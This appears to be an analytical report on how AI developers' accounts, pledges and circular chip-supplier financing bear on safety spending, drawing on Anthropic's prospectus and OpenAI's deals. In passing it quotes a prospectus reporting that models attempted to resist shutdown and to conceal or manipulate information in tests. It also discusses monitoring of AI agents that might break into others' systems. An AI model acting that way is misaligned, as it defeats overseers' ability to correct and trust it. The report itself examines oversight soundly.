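Securities rules can also give a company a reason to withhold financial information, but only temporarily. American law limits what a company may say publicly while it prepares to sell shares, to stop it from promoting them outside the prospectus. Lawyers tend to recommend caution, even though the rules allow ordinary factual information about the business. OpenAI, which had filed confidentially by June 2026, could plausibly give this reason now, but it would not explain withholding the figure during the nearly three years between the Superalignment pledge and the filing. The reason is weaker for a company that has already published its prospectus, since it could have included the figure there. An accountant could check the records during the quiet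 period and publish the result afterwards.

Fear of criticism is another reason developers withhold spending figures, though they are less likely to admit it. A company that reports spending 8% on safety invites complaints that it should spend a third, while a competitor that reports nothing avoids them. Even a fairly conscientious company therefore has a reason to keep quiet. That reason would be weaker if an accountant reported only whether the company had kept its pledge, or if every developer had to publish its figures.

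When a company can have its finances checked confidentially, refusing is more suspicious than not publishing them. If 80% of companies that keep their promise and 20% of those that break it would agree to a check, a refusal would lower the outsider's belief that the company is keeping its promise from 60% to about 27%. A refusal would not prove that the company had broken its promise, because a check would still require money and staff time, and the company might worry about leaks.

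### When a promise stops being worth keeping

A developer that made a pledge sincerely and kept it last year may still break it next year. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) described this problem, which economists now call time inconsistency, in government policy. A government that wants more inventions has good reason to promise patents. But once the inventions exist, society would gain from letting everyone use them freely, so the government is tempted to withdraw the protection. Even a far-sighted government, choosing at each point what is best from then on, can face this temptation. Inventors who foresee this will invest less unless something binds the government to its original promise.

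A safety pledge can create the same temptation. The developer gets much of the benefit early, in recruits and public goodwill, and pays most of the cost later. Leike's remark that the Superalignment pledge had been an effective retention tool fits this pattern, since OpenAI got that benefit before it had delivered the promised compute.

Reputation can sometimes hold a company to its word without a binding contract. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) studied firms that could secretly sell goods of lower quality than they had promised. They showed that a firm interested only in money keeps its promise when the future profits it would lose by cheating are worth more today than the one-time gain.

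For instance, suppose a reputation for safety earns a developer an extra $300 million a year, and breaking its pledge would save it $2 billion once. At an interest rate of 5%, an endless stream of $300 million a year is worth $6 billion today, so the developer keeps its pledge. Now suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the company will fail. The same reputation is then worth only $1.8 billion, so breaking the pledge becomes more profitable, even if everyone at the company is as sincere about safety as before.

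Financial opacity makes this worse because outsiders who cannot see a company's cash, debts and purchase commitments cannot tell whether its chance of failing is closer to 1% or 10%, and may never find out that it broke its promise. In Klein and Leffler's basic model, all customers learn of cheating by the next period, but they noted that poorer communication would make cheating more profitable. If outsiders detected only one breach in four, even the secure developer in the example would expect to lose just $1.5 billion by breaking its pledge, less than the $2 billion it would save.

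Real developers may be more reliable than Klein and Leffler's model implies, because it assumes that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, whereas some people who run AI companies probably do care about safety. Researchers may also resign and complain in public, as Leike did, which makes a breach more damaging to the company. But a developer can often rewrite a voluntary commitment instead of openly breaking it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) lists such unilateral revisions among the weaknesses of AI companies' commitments, and adds that rivals can gain an advantage by spending less on safety.

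How a company raises money also affects how credible its promises are. *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* (Maksimovic and Titman, 1991) shows that debt can make a company's promises of quality less credible, but may make them more credible if the company's assets would sell for a high price in liquidation. This is plausibly because shareholders have less to gain from running down the company's reputation and selling its assets if the proceeds go to lenders. *Product Market Efficiency* models outside financing and shows that short-term claims can discourage a company from secretly lowering quality, because outside investors capture most of the gain.

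An outsider needs to know the terms of a developer's financing, the resale value of its chips and data centers, and when its bills fall due, as well as whether it has borrowed heavily. These all affect how long a promise remains worth keeping for the developer.

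## What do developers' accounts show about safety spending?

Anthropic's prospectus is the fullest public record of what an AI developer earns, spends and owes. It includes the company's cash holdings, its commitments to pay for computing power, and its research costs. Neither the prospectus nor the accounts of SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta appear to give a figure for safety spending. To publish one, a company would have to decide which of its costs count as safety costs, and that choice could change the figure severalfold.

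### Anthropic's revenue, costs and cash

*Anthropic IPO* (Bercea, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The company had an operating loss of $693 million in that half-year, so its operating costs were almost $17 billion. Research and development reportedly accounted for $9.74 billion, or 57%, of those costs.

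Compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion over the same six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Adding this to research spending gives about $18.7 billion, which is more than the company's total operating costs, so at least $1.7 billion of compute must be counted in both figures. The overlap is probably much larger, because the $7.2 billion not spent on research also has to cover pay for sales and administrative staff. These totals do not show how much compute went to research, let alone to safety research.

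Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure fell from about $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

Readers of the filing disagree about whether Anthropic makes money. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, called it unprofitable under standard accounting rules, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called it profitable. Both are right, because they used different measures. Parekh gives four for the first half of 2026:

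| Measure | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Net result | −$80.7 billion | Everything, including changes in the value of financial contracts |
| Operating result | −$0.7 billion | Revenue less the costs of running the business |
| Adjusted operating result | +$1.6 billion | The same, without some costs that Anthropic chose to leave out |
| Operating cash flow | +$3.9 billion | Cash the business took in, less cash it paid out |

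About $72.4 billion of the net loss came from convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and similar contracts. As Anthropic's value rose, the shares it owed the lenders became more valuable, and it had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid out no cash. The operating result and cash flow are therefore much more useful than the net loss for judging whether Anthropic could afford its safety teams.

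The October filing included no figures after the end of June, and some people accused Anthropic of hiding a bad third quarter. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier and full statements would have taken longer to prepare. Anthropic filed the missing figures on November 2. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue had risen to $16.96 billion, but that the company had an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Although the third quarter was worse, Mowshowitz was probably right about why the October filing omitted it.

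Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute used under short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for its donation matching program. Some of those donations may well go to AI safety charities, but they do not fund the company's own safety work.

The audited annual accounts in the prospectus run to the end of 2025, and the figures for nine months of 2026 are unaudited. This matters more for Anthropic than for a slower-growing company, because those nine months account for about 87% of its revenue since the start of 2023. Audited figures for 2026 should come with its annual report in early 2027.

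At the end of June, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding, according to Parekh. Share sales in November added well over $100 billion. Ortutay reported debt of $6.2 billion, which is small relative to the cash and much smaller relative to what the company has agreed to pay its suppliers.

### Why the commitment totals differ

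Published totals for Anthropic's purchase commitments range from roughly $800 billion to $895.4 billion. Parekh and Mowshowitz both gave the lower figure, a rough sum from October, when Anthropic described its contracts with individual suppliers but left the overall total blank. The higher figure is the official total in the November 2 amendment.

Rijo noted that Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the two filings, which explains only about $7 billion of the increase. Newer contracts probably explain much of the rest. Bercea reported from the final prospectus of November 18 that Anthropic had signed or amended agreements worth about $105.7 billion after September 30, though the October sums may already have included some of these. The final total was about $900.9 billion. Bercea writes for a website that earns referral fees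 from financial companies, which is a reason for some caution, but the figures that overlap with Rijo's match.

The total also depends on which contracts count. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) broke down the November 2 figure:

| Part of the commitments | Amount |
|---|---|
| Due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026 | $69.8 billion |
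| Due by the end of 2030, including those 12 months | $447.5 billion |
| Due later, almost all of it between 2031 and 2045 | $447.9 billion |
| **Official total** | **$895.4 billion** |
| Part of the total that Anthropic could cancel or that depends on conditions | $213.8 billion |
| Estimated payments outside the total, under contracts with no fixed amount | $150–175 billion |

An analyst could defensibly lower the total to about $682 billion by excluding contracts that Anthropic could cancel or that depend on conditions, or raise it to about $1.07 trillion by using the upper estimate for contracts with no fixed amount.

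The near-term payments are firmer. Only about $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due in the first year is cancellable or conditional, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon, suppliers that also own shares in it, set minimum payments that it generally owes whether or not it uses the capacity. That leaves about $65.5 billion, due by the end of September 2027, that Anthropic cannot easily avoid paying, even if it would rather spend some of the money on safety.

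Anthropic told investors that all this spending supports research, model development, customer demand and its own use of its AI model, Claude. Safety work presumably falls mostly under research and model development, which also include a great deal of other work.

### How Anthropic describes its safety work to investors

On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic describes its legal structure as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety. It states its public purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Neither statement includes an amount of money, compute or staff.

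Anthropic writes much more about what could go wrong. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) quoted a passage saying that the company's models had shown "attempts to resist shutdown, conceal or manipulate information" in tests. Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026) reported that the company also warned that human reviewers might not keep pace with its AI agents.

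In the November amendment, Anthropic warned more specifically that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. According to Rijo, this could trigger extra safety rules. Anthropic does not appear to have estimated what those rules would cost, although investors could learn what it owed Google to the nearest $100 million.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had written its prospectus to sound as much like a normal company as possible, playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. On his reading, Anthropic would slow development only if the whole industry did. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, sounded firmer on the first day of trading. Direct Message News reported that he promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident they are safe.

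Lawyers write prospectuses to protect companies from lawsuits, so Anthropic may be willing to do more than it told investors. But a promise with no budget or date leaves very little for an accountant to check. Chakravorti (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI companies need a second prospectus about risks to everyone else. Such a document might cover safety spending, but if it only listed dangers without figures, accountants would still have very little to check.

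In coverage of the filing, the closest figure to a cost of safety is the revenue Anthropic could lose from customers it has flagged. EconoTimes reported that these customers accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue and that tighter enforcement could slow the company's growth. If that share held in the third quarter, they brought in roughly $0.85 billion to $1.2 billion, which suggests that strict enforcement could cost more than many research programs. This is only a loose measure of the cost of safety, because a company may flag customers for fraud or for being in a banned country as well as for dangerous use.

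Staff numbers give limited evidence of safety spending. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Bercea. In 2024 it estimated that a stricter security standard would require 5% to 10% of its employees, which would now be 265 to 530 people. It does not appear to publish how many people do this work.

### What the other developers report

SpaceX's AI segment includes both Grok and a business that rents out computing capacity. Bercea put Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX's AI subsidiary at up to $120.5 billion, running into 2029, so some of the chips SpaceX buys for the segment will presumably run a rival's models. Even if xAI's safety spending leaked, dividing it by the segment's costs would understate the share of xAI's own work that goes to safety.

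Alphabet reported spending about $49 billion on research and development in 2024, and Meta about $44 billion. Both figures come from audited annual accounts and cover far more than AI models. Alphabet reports some shared AI research, including the development of its general models, under "Alphabet-level activities", together with various corporate costs. Meta's 2024 accounts had one segment for its social media apps and another for headsets and similar devices. They showed that the devices segment lost $17.7 billion that year, but not how much Meta spent on its language models.

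OpenAI publishes no accounts, so outsiders have to work out its costs from other records. Press reports in 2025, based on figures the company had given shareholders, put its research and development expense for the first half of that year at $6.7 billion, more than one and a half times its revenue of $4.3 billion. The reported figures do not include a separate amount for safety work.

Microsoft has to report its share of OpenAI's results because it owns a large stake. In the quarter that ended in September 2025, its share of OpenAI's losses lowered Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion. Dividing that by 27%, Microsoft's stake after the restructuring a month later, implies that OpenAI lost about $11.5 billion that quarter. The estimate is rough because Microsoft's earlier stake was different and its figure is after tax. Microsoft's accounts are much more reliable than a leak, but they only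 show OpenAI's overall result, which includes items unrelated to running the business.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made internal emails and sworn testimony public. These records are genuine, but each side chose them to support its case about who should control the company, so they give an incomplete picture of its costs. OpenAI's oldest financial records are easier to use. As a charity, it had to file public tax returns, and its 2017 return shows $7.9 million spent on cloud computing. Its cloud bill is now enormous, and outsiders can no longer see it.

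Anthropic's listing helps test how far to trust figures that companies give investors privately. According to R&D World, Anthropic had told investors to expect an operating profit of about $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. It later reported a profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion in its filing. Revenue was about 6% higher than forecast, while profit was 74% higher. Profit is a small difference between two large numbers, so modest errors in either can change it a lot. Forecasts are also harder to get right than reports of past results, but the gap is still a good reason to trust press reports about OpenAI's revenue more than those about its losses.

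| Developer and period | Best public record | How reliable it is | Narrowest figure that includes safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024–2025 | Audited annual accounts | High | Research and development |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | Unaudited accounts in the prospectus | Fairly high | Research and development |
| xAI, third quarter of 2026 | SpaceX's unaudited AI segment | Fairly high for the segment, low for xAI's own models | Costs of the segment |
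| Google DeepMind and Meta, 2024 | Audited accounts of the whole group | High for the group, low for the AI work | Research and development of the whole group |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Microsoft's filings | Moderate, and only for the overall loss | None |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Press reports of figures given to shareholders | Moderate for revenue, lower for profit and loss | Research and development |
| OpenAI, various years | Court records | High for what a document contains, low as a guide to costs | None |

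### Why an audit would not find the safety budget

American companies usually group their operating costs by function, such as research and development, sales and marketing, or administration. They may also group costs by type, such as salaries or rent. Safety is a purpose, so spending on it can appear under any of these headings. The salaries of researchers who study deception in models belong under research and development, while those of lawyers who write the rules for customers probably fall under administration. The computing power used to screen customers' requests is probably part of the cost of providing the service.

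If a developer moved $300 million of spending on chips and salaries from its safety team to a team building a coding product, its total research and development spending would stay the same, so the auditor would have no error to report.

Auditors also apply a materiality threshold. Under US securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Auditors often start with a percentage, such as 5% of profit or up to 1% of revenue. One percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is about $332 million. A safety program that costs less than that could be very important to the public and still fall below the threshold.

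The SEC's staff have warned companies not to judge an amount's importance by percentages alone, since a small amount can matter for other reasons. Safety is part of what Anthropic sells, so an investor might reasonably care whether the company pays for it. That is a reason to check specific claims about safety, but it does not give safety spending its own line in the accounts.

American rules on segment reporting generally define a segment as a part of the business that can earn revenue, has its own financial information, and has results that the chief executive or another top decision-maker regularly reviews. A safety team usually sells nothing, so it would rarely qualify. Since 2024, though, listed companies have also had to disclose significant expenses within a segment if the top decision-maker regularly receives figures for them and they count towards the segment's reported profit.

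Under this rule, an AI company might have to publish its safety costs if its chief executive regularly received a figure for them and the amount was large enough. That no figure has been published is therefore weak evidence that the chief executive receives no such figure, that the amount is too small, or that it does not meet the rule's other conditions. The rule also gives a company that would rather not publish its safety costs a slight reason not to track them in this way.

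A newer rule, Accounting Standards Update 2024-03, will require listed companies to break down their expenses in more detail, showing how much of each relevant heading in the income statement consists of inventory purchases, employee pay, depreciation and amortization. The rule first applies to financial years that start after December 15, 2026. A company whose financial year is the calendar year will publish its first breakdown in early 2028, in its annual report for 2027, and will add quarterly breakdowns later in 2028.

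If the new table showed that a developer paid its research staff $3 billion, that would set an upper limit on the pay of its safety researchers, but not a very useful one. The breakdown will probably be less helpful for compute. If a developer owns its servers, their cost appears as depreciation, but if it buys computing power as a cloud service, much of the cost may fall into a remainder that the developer only has to describe in words. The accounts of two developers with identical safety programs could therefore look quite different just because one rents its chips.

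### Costs that serve safety and sales at once

Even a developer that published its full accounts would have trouble reporting a single figure for safety spending, because much of the work that makes models safer also makes them easier to sell. Accountants call this kind of expense a joint cost. Their usual example is a farm animal that provides both meat and hide. The farmer knows what the animal cost to raise, but there is no single correct way to divide that cost between the two products.

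Training AI models on people's judgments of their answers serves both safety and commercial purposes. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including members of their safety teams, developed an influential version of the method in 2017, partly to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. The method makes models less likely to help with dangerous requests and makes them follow instructions well enough that millions of people pay for them.

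Spending on security, monitoring and tests before release is also hard to classify, because it can serve both safety and commercial ends. Monitoring can catch an agent that is breaking into another company's systems, or one that is wasting a customer's money. A test for dangerous abilities may also reveal faults that would have embarrassed the company after launch.

Suppose a developer has a research budget of $10 billion and spends $2 billion of it on work that improves safety in some way. The table uses invented numbers to show what it could report under three definitions. The narrow definition counts only research whose main purpose is safety. The extra-cost definition counts what the developer would stop spending if it cared only about sales. The broad definition counts everything that improves safety.

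| Activity | Cost | Narrow | Extra cost | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on deception and control | $300m | $300m | $300m | $300m |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | $200m | – | $200m | $200m |
| Monitoring of AI agents | $400m | – | $200m | $400m |
| Protection of models from theft | $300m | – | $75m | $300m |
| Training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | $800m | – | – | $800m |
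| **Reported as safety** | | **$300m** | **$775m** | **$2,000m** |
| **Share of the research budget** | | **3%** | **7.75%** | **20%** |

The developer could raise its reported safety share of research spending from 3% to 20% without hiring anyone or running more tests. Applied to Anthropic's reported research expense for the first half of 2026, those percentages would be about $290 million and $1.95 billion. Anthropic's share may be outside that range.

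The extra-cost definition is probably the best guide to what a company is giving up for safety, but it depends on guessing what the company would do if its motives were different. It can also give odd results. If business customers started insisting on tests for dangerous abilities, the developer would run them for commercial reasons, and its safety share would fall to 5.75% even though the tests would protect the public just as well as before.

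Safety spending is easier to check under the narrow definition, because a company can usually say which people and computing jobs belong to a safety research team. But this definition leaves out a lot of useful work and could reward a company for keeping its safety researchers away from its products. The broad definition includes that work, but it also lets a company count as safety spending most of what any competent software business would do anyway.

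For many purposes, which definition a developer uses matters less than whether it keeps using it. If the narrow share fell from 3% to 1% in a year, outsiders would have good reason to ask what had happened, even if they thought 3% was the wrong figure. They would learn nothing from a rise from 3% to 20% if the developer had switched to the broad definition. A list of activities and their costs would be more useful than either percentage, because readers could apply their own definition.

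### OpenAI's 20% for monitoring

OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers. This is one of the few published figures for the cost of a specific safety measure. It is a different kind of figure from the 20% in the Superalignment pledge, which was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured when it made the pledge.

In 2023, OpenAI pledged to set aside part of a fixed amount of compute for research. Managers could give that compute to another team without slowing the company's other work, and might even speed it up. The monitoring figure is an estimate of the extra cost of monitoring other work, and that cost is proportional to how much monitored work OpenAI runs. OpenAI would not break a promise if monitoring turned out to add 10% or 30%.

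A fall in spending is easier to interpret for safety research than for monitoring. If a research team receives half the compute it was promised, the company has cut the resources for that research. If monitoring costs half as much as before, the company may have stopped watching some of its AI agents, or its engineers may have found a cheaper way to watch them all.

In the invented budget, the $400 million for monitoring would be 20% of $2 billion of covered work. If engineers cut the extra cost to 10% by having a small model screen routine activity and pass only suspicious cases to a larger one, monitoring would cost $200 million. If the developer kept the savings, its safety share under the broad definition would drop from 20% to about 18%, even if the cheaper system caught as many problems. A rule that required a fixed share for safety would discourage that improvement, unless the company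 had to spend the savings on other safety work.

Whether all of the 20% counts as safety spending also depends on the definition. OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to stop its agents from attacking other companies, since it could face lawsuits and lose customers if it failed. Under the extra-cost definition, OpenAI could count only the monitoring that goes beyond what a purely commercial company would pay for.

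Monitoring should still be easier to measure than most safety work, because a monitor is a program and OpenAI can log the computing power it uses. An accountant could compare those logs with logs of the monitored work to check whether 20% is about right. Converting the percentage to dollars would also require the cost of the monitored work, which OpenAI does not appear to have published.

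## How do circular investments work, and what do they make hard to judge?

AI developers raise some of their money from the companies that sell them chips and computing capacity. In a circular investment, a supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money, or a similar sum, on the supplier's products. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 25, 2026, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). It focused on AI developers, companies that finance data centers, and other private firms.

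### A $10 billion example

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chip maker's chips. At a gross margin of 70%, close to the 74.8% Nvidia reported for the quarter that ended in October 2026, the chips cost $3 billion to make. Since the $10 billion comes back to the chip maker, its net spending is only the $3 billion for manufacturing.

| | Chip maker | Developer |
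|---|---|---|
| Announcement | $10b investment | $10b funding round |
| Income statement | $10b of sales and $7b of gross profit | Cost of the chips, spread over several years |
| New assets | $10b of shares | $10b of chips |
| Change in cash | −$3b | None |

The developer has raised $10 billion, but it cannot use any of it to pay safety researchers. It could give its safety team some of the chips, which would help a lot if the team were as short of compute as Superalignment was. But running the chips also requires buildings, electricity and engineers, so the developer may need more cash after the deal than before.

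If the developer would have bought the chips anyway, the investment frees $10 billion that it had set aside for them, and it can spend that money on salaries or anything else. The effect on its free cash therefore depends on what it would have done without the deal, which outsiders can't observe.

The chip maker's cash flow statement can also mislead readers. It shows $7 billion coming in from operations and, in a separate section, $10 billion going out on investments, so someone who reads only the first section sees a very profitable sale. In its report for the quarter ended July 26, 2026, Nvidia (2026) showed $74.4 billion of cash from operations over six months and, further down, $42.4 billion spent on shares.

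### What suppliers have paid and what they have only promised

Headline totals for these deals often include money a supplier has paid, money that depends on later events, and plans the companies have dropped.

| Deal | Paid or issued | Conditional | Changed or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI | $30b agreed in the February 2026 funding round | Guarantee of up to $105b if OpenAI defaults on a lease | Plan to invest up to $100b |
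| AMD and OpenAI | Warrant for 160m AMD shares | The shares themselves | – |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $11.6b of a promised $13b by September 2025 | – | Microsoft's first claim on OpenAI's computing contracts |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $18b by June 2026 | Up to $15b | – |
| Google and Anthropic | $10b in 2026, besides earlier and later share purchases | Up to $30b | – |
| Broadcom and Anthropic | – | Up to $42b of credit for chip rent | – |

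The agreement between Nvidia and OpenAI has changed the most. In September 2025 they signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion while OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, measured by the electricity they can use. Fortune (2025) reported that the money would arrive in stages as each gigawatt came into use, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia now puts the full cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*). On those figures, OpenAI would have had to find another $40 billion to $50 billion for every $10 billion it received.

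Ten weeks later, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the companies still had no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the $100 billion was "never a commitment" (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia invested a much smaller sum in OpenAI's ordinary funding round that month.

The two companies' next big deal involved a guarantee instead of cash. In July 2026 the press reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for an OpenAI data center in Ohio and separately finance $350 billion of chip purchases. According to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026), Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% in a morning, and the price of insuring its bonds against default had its largest intraday rise since active trading in that insurance began the previous November. Nvidia signed the guarantee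 in August, with a cap of $105 billion.

Under this deal SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will build the Ohio campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia's guarantee covers defined parts of the rent and power bills and a minimum value for the site, according to its *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*. The guarantee takes effect in phases between 2028 and 2030 and shrinks as OpenAI pays. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia has to cover a shortfall rather than all of OpenAI's obligations, according to Euronext. OpenAI receives no cash from the deal and takes on 20 years of payments, but the guarantee lets its landlord borrow on better terms.

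Nvidia denies that the arrangement is circular, because OpenAI will pay the lease. That is fair with respect to the rent, but Nvidia also expects each generation of its systems at the site to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, so it is clearly supporting the rent in order to sell chips. The companies also have overlapping ownership ties. Nvidia (2026) announced that it was investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, in which OpenAI was already an investor.

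AMD, Nvidia's main rival, rewards OpenAI with shares for buying its chips. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million shares at one cent each (AMD, 2025). OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it buys chips, from the first gigawatt to the sixth. AMD's share price must also reach certain targets, the highest being $600, and the full amount would be almost a tenth of the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs*. At $600 a share, the stake would be worth $96 billion.

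OpenAI described its warrant for AMD shares as a way to align the two companies' interests. OpenAI could also eventually sell the shares and spend the money on any purpose, including safety staff. But it would first have to buy an enormous number of chips, and AMD's shares would have to perform well.

Press reports in 2023 said that much of Microsoft's older investment in OpenAI came as credits for Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI could use to run experiments but not to pay salaries. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's new computing contracts before other suppliers could.

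Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026 and could provide another $15 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option*, 2026). Anthropic has to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, so even the full $33 billion from Amazon would cover at most 30% of that. The ratio is similar for Google, which invested $10 billion in 2026 (Baker, *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia*, 2026) and may provide $30 billion more, while Anthropic owes it at least $121.3 billion (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). Most of the money for these contracts therefore has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

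Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of non-voting shares when Anthropic listed. Exercising this option would reduce the amount remaining under a linked financing agreement, so adding the two headline figures would count some of the money twice.

Anthropic's deal with its chip supplier, Broadcom, is the closest to the invented example. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, in place of rent for the chips, and that Anthropic can never draw the money as cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. At that rate, a billion dollars of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. While Anthropic is drawing on the notes, it saves cash that it could spend on safety, but it would be spending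 borrowed money.

### What the accounting rules catch and miss

American accounting rules deal with some of these problems. A supplier that pays a customer and gets nothing separate in return has to deduct the payment from its revenue, as it would a discount. Shares count as something separate, so the chip maker in the example can report $10 billion of sales if it paid a fair price for the shares. If the shares were worth only $8 billion, it should treat the other $2 billion as a discount and report $8 billion of sales.

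This rule is hard to apply to a private developer because its shares have no quoted price. The best evidence of their value is often the price that other investors paid in the same funding round, and some of those investors may also be suppliers. AMD's case is simpler. Its warrant pays a customer, OpenAI, in shares, so AMD has to deduct the warrant's value from revenue as OpenAI earns the shares.

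Companies must also disclose material related-party transactions, or deals with their owners, directors, executives or firms they have a stake in. The accounting rules generally cover anyone with more than 10% of the votes. They also cover deals in which one company has significant influence over the other, which accountants usually presume at 20% of the votes. A supplier with a small or non-voting stake can fall outside these tests, even if its contracts are large. Anthropic described its biggest supply contracts in its prospectus, so the gap in the rules probably did little harm here.

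A company that owns a small stake in a private developer can usually keep it on the books at cost until the developer sells similar shares at a different price. The company then has to record the difference as a gain or loss. A new funding round at a higher price can therefore raise a supplier's profit without the supplier selling anything. Nvidia's gains on all its shareholdings came to $23.7 billion in the six months to July 26, 2026, about 17% of its profit before tax. In the next quarter they fell to $1.8 billion, which included a $1 billion loss on shares that don't trade on a market, according to Osmonbekov.

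Microsoft instead records a share of OpenAI's losses, so a developer can raise one supplier's reported profit and lower another's at the same time. Neither figure helps much in estimating how much cash the developer has.

Outsiders know the terms of AMD's warrant and the cap on Nvidia's guarantee because both companies are listed and had to file them. OpenAI's accounts would show how much of its funding arrived as cash and what it has to spend to receive the rest. Anthropic's contracts are public, but large parts are blacked out. According to Rijo, the missing details include chip prices, the amounts of capacity that unlock Amazon's money and the revenue targets that unlock Google's.

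### From chip deals to safety budgets

The Broadcom notes and the cloud credits are fairly good evidence that a developer's headline funding can be much larger than the money it is free to spend. This could leave less money for safety work, but it is an inference that any developer's safety budget has shrunk as a result. A developer with plenty of customers can pay its researchers out of revenue, and Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026.

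Circular investments also make a developer's valuation less informative. An ordinary investor who pays $10 billion for shares loses money if they are worth less than that. The chip maker in the example spent only $3 billion making the chips, so it breaks even if the shares are worth $3 billion. If the deal valued the developer at $500 billion, the chip maker would profit as long as the developer was really worth more than $150 billion.

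This is only true if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. When chips are scarce, the chip maker gives up as much as any other investor, because it could have sold them to another buyer for $10 billion in cash. AI chips were mostly scarce in 2025 and 2026, so the prices suppliers paid for shares were probably a better guide than this example implies.

A price set by investors who don't sell chips is even better evidence of a developer's value. Anthropic got such a price in November 2026, when the public bought its shares. OpenAI's valuation still comes from private rounds in which Amazon and Nvidia were major investors. Baker pointed out that money from such large companies also makes other investors more willing to join, so a supplier can affect the price even when it provides little of the money. This matters for safety because a developer that is counting on selling more shares at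 a high price may be less financially secure than it appears.

Demand for computing power is harder to judge for the same reason. A large chip order normally suggests that a developer expects many paying customers. The order is weaker evidence of that if the seller supplied the money or agreed to cover the rent.

Suppliers that also invest in a developer gain some influence over the compute it needs. According to Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center*, only Nvidia's systems can go into the space it is guaranteeing in Ohio, which shuts AMD and Broadcom out of OpenAI's largest planned campus. Before October 2025, OpenAI had to offer new computing contracts to Microsoft first. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have influence over Anthropic through its sales, because cloud providers' marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026,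 up from 11% in 2023.

There is much less evidence that suppliers influence decisions about safety. In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the approval of a safety board the two companies shared. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. The episode shows that an investor skipped a developer's safety process, but not that it used its control of compute to do so.

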